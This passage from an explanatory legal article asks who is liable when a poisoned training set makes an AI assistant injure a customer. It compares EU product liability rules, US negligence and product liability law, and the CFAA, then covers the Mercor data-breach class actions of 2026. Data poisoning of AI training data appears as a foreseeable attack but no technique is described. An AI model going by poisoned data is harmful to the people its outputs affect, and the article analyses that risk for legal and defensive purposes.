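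The data supplier could be liable alongside the developer if what it supplies is a component, meaning any tangible or intangible item, or a related service, integrated into a product or connected with it. A live temperature feed that the assistant needs to work would qualify as a related service. It is less clear whether a training set is a component, because it shapes the weights but the finished model does not contain the recordings as separate parts. If a court decides that it is not, the customer has to prove that the supplier was careless under national law.

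In the United States, where state law governs most such claims, an injured person would usually begin with a negligence claim. She must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused her injury. Defendants often argue that a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation, but this argument fails if they should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. A developer can hardly call data poisoning unforeseeable after years of published research on it. The NSA's guidance on data security is voluntary, but her lawyers could use it as evidence of which precautions are reasonable.

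Product liability would sometimes spare her from proving carelessness, although the rules vary by state and kind of defect. American courts have also struggled to distinguish products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. That early ruling does not bind other courts.

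She could also try to sue the attacker under the CFAA, because physical injury is one of the harms that permits a civil suit. She would have to sue the camera maker under state law, because the CFAA expressly excludes civil actions for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware.

The biggest practical difference between the EU and parts of the United States is who bears the attacker's share if nobody finds the attacker. Suppose a court considers the attacker 50 per cent responsible, the developer 20, the camera maker 20 and the supplier 10:

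| Rule | What she can recover without the attacker |
|---|---|
| EU: the developer is liable in full | 30,000 |
| US state where each defendant is liable for the whole loss | 30,000 |
| US state where each defendant pays only its share, and the attacker counts | 15,000 |
| The same, if she can prove her case only against the developer | 6,000 |

States differ on both rules, and some make an exception for defendants whose job was to prevent the very crime that took place.

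A developer that pays all the compensation may later recover some or all of it. The directive lets a company that has compensated the injured person claim against others liable for the same damage, so the developer could pursue the camera maker, using the provenance record to show which devices made the false recordings. Its claim against the supplier would depend mainly on their contract. If that contract limits the supplier's liability to the price of the recordings, say €5,000, the developer has to pay the rest itself or insure against it. This limit does not affect the injured customer, because the directive forbids companies to restrict their liability towards her by contract.

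If the camera maker bought its firmware from a small enterprise and agreed in the contract not to seek reimbursement, it has no claim against that enterprise for a defect in the firmware. This lets small firms sell components without risking bankruptcy, but the manufacturer bears the loss and so has more reason to check the code.

### The lawsuits against Mercor

HR Dive reports that after the Mercor breach, at least four proposed class actions reached a federal court in northern California in April 2026. The plaintiffs are independent contractors who had used Mercor to find work training AI models. They accuse the company of failing to train its staff in cybersecurity, and their claims include negligence, breach of an implied contract and violation of California's unfair competition law.

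By 23 April, there were at least seven such suits, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputed the suits' "speculative claims". *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, lists recorded interviews, facial data, background checks, bank details and screenshots from contractors' computers among the information at risk. Hausfeld's complaint also relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates background checks. These are one side's allegations, and the firm is looking for more clients.

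All of these suits are about the contractors' personal data. None of the published descriptions mentions a claim that somebody altered labels or recordings, or that a model changed as a result. A contractor can point to a bank number she gave Mercor that an intruder may now have. A developer that suspected altered labels would first have to show which ones had changed, and would probably handle the dispute under its contract with Mercor.

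One of the suits tests how far responsibility extends along the chain of suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that five job applicants and workers are suing Mercor and two of its vendors, LiteLLM and Delve AI, arguing that all three negligently failed to protect their information. If the claim against LiteLLM succeeds, people who have no contract with a software maker could hold it responsible for what happened after attackers altered its packages. The customer with the burned hand would face the same obstacle in a negligence claim against the camera maker, because they have no contract with it.
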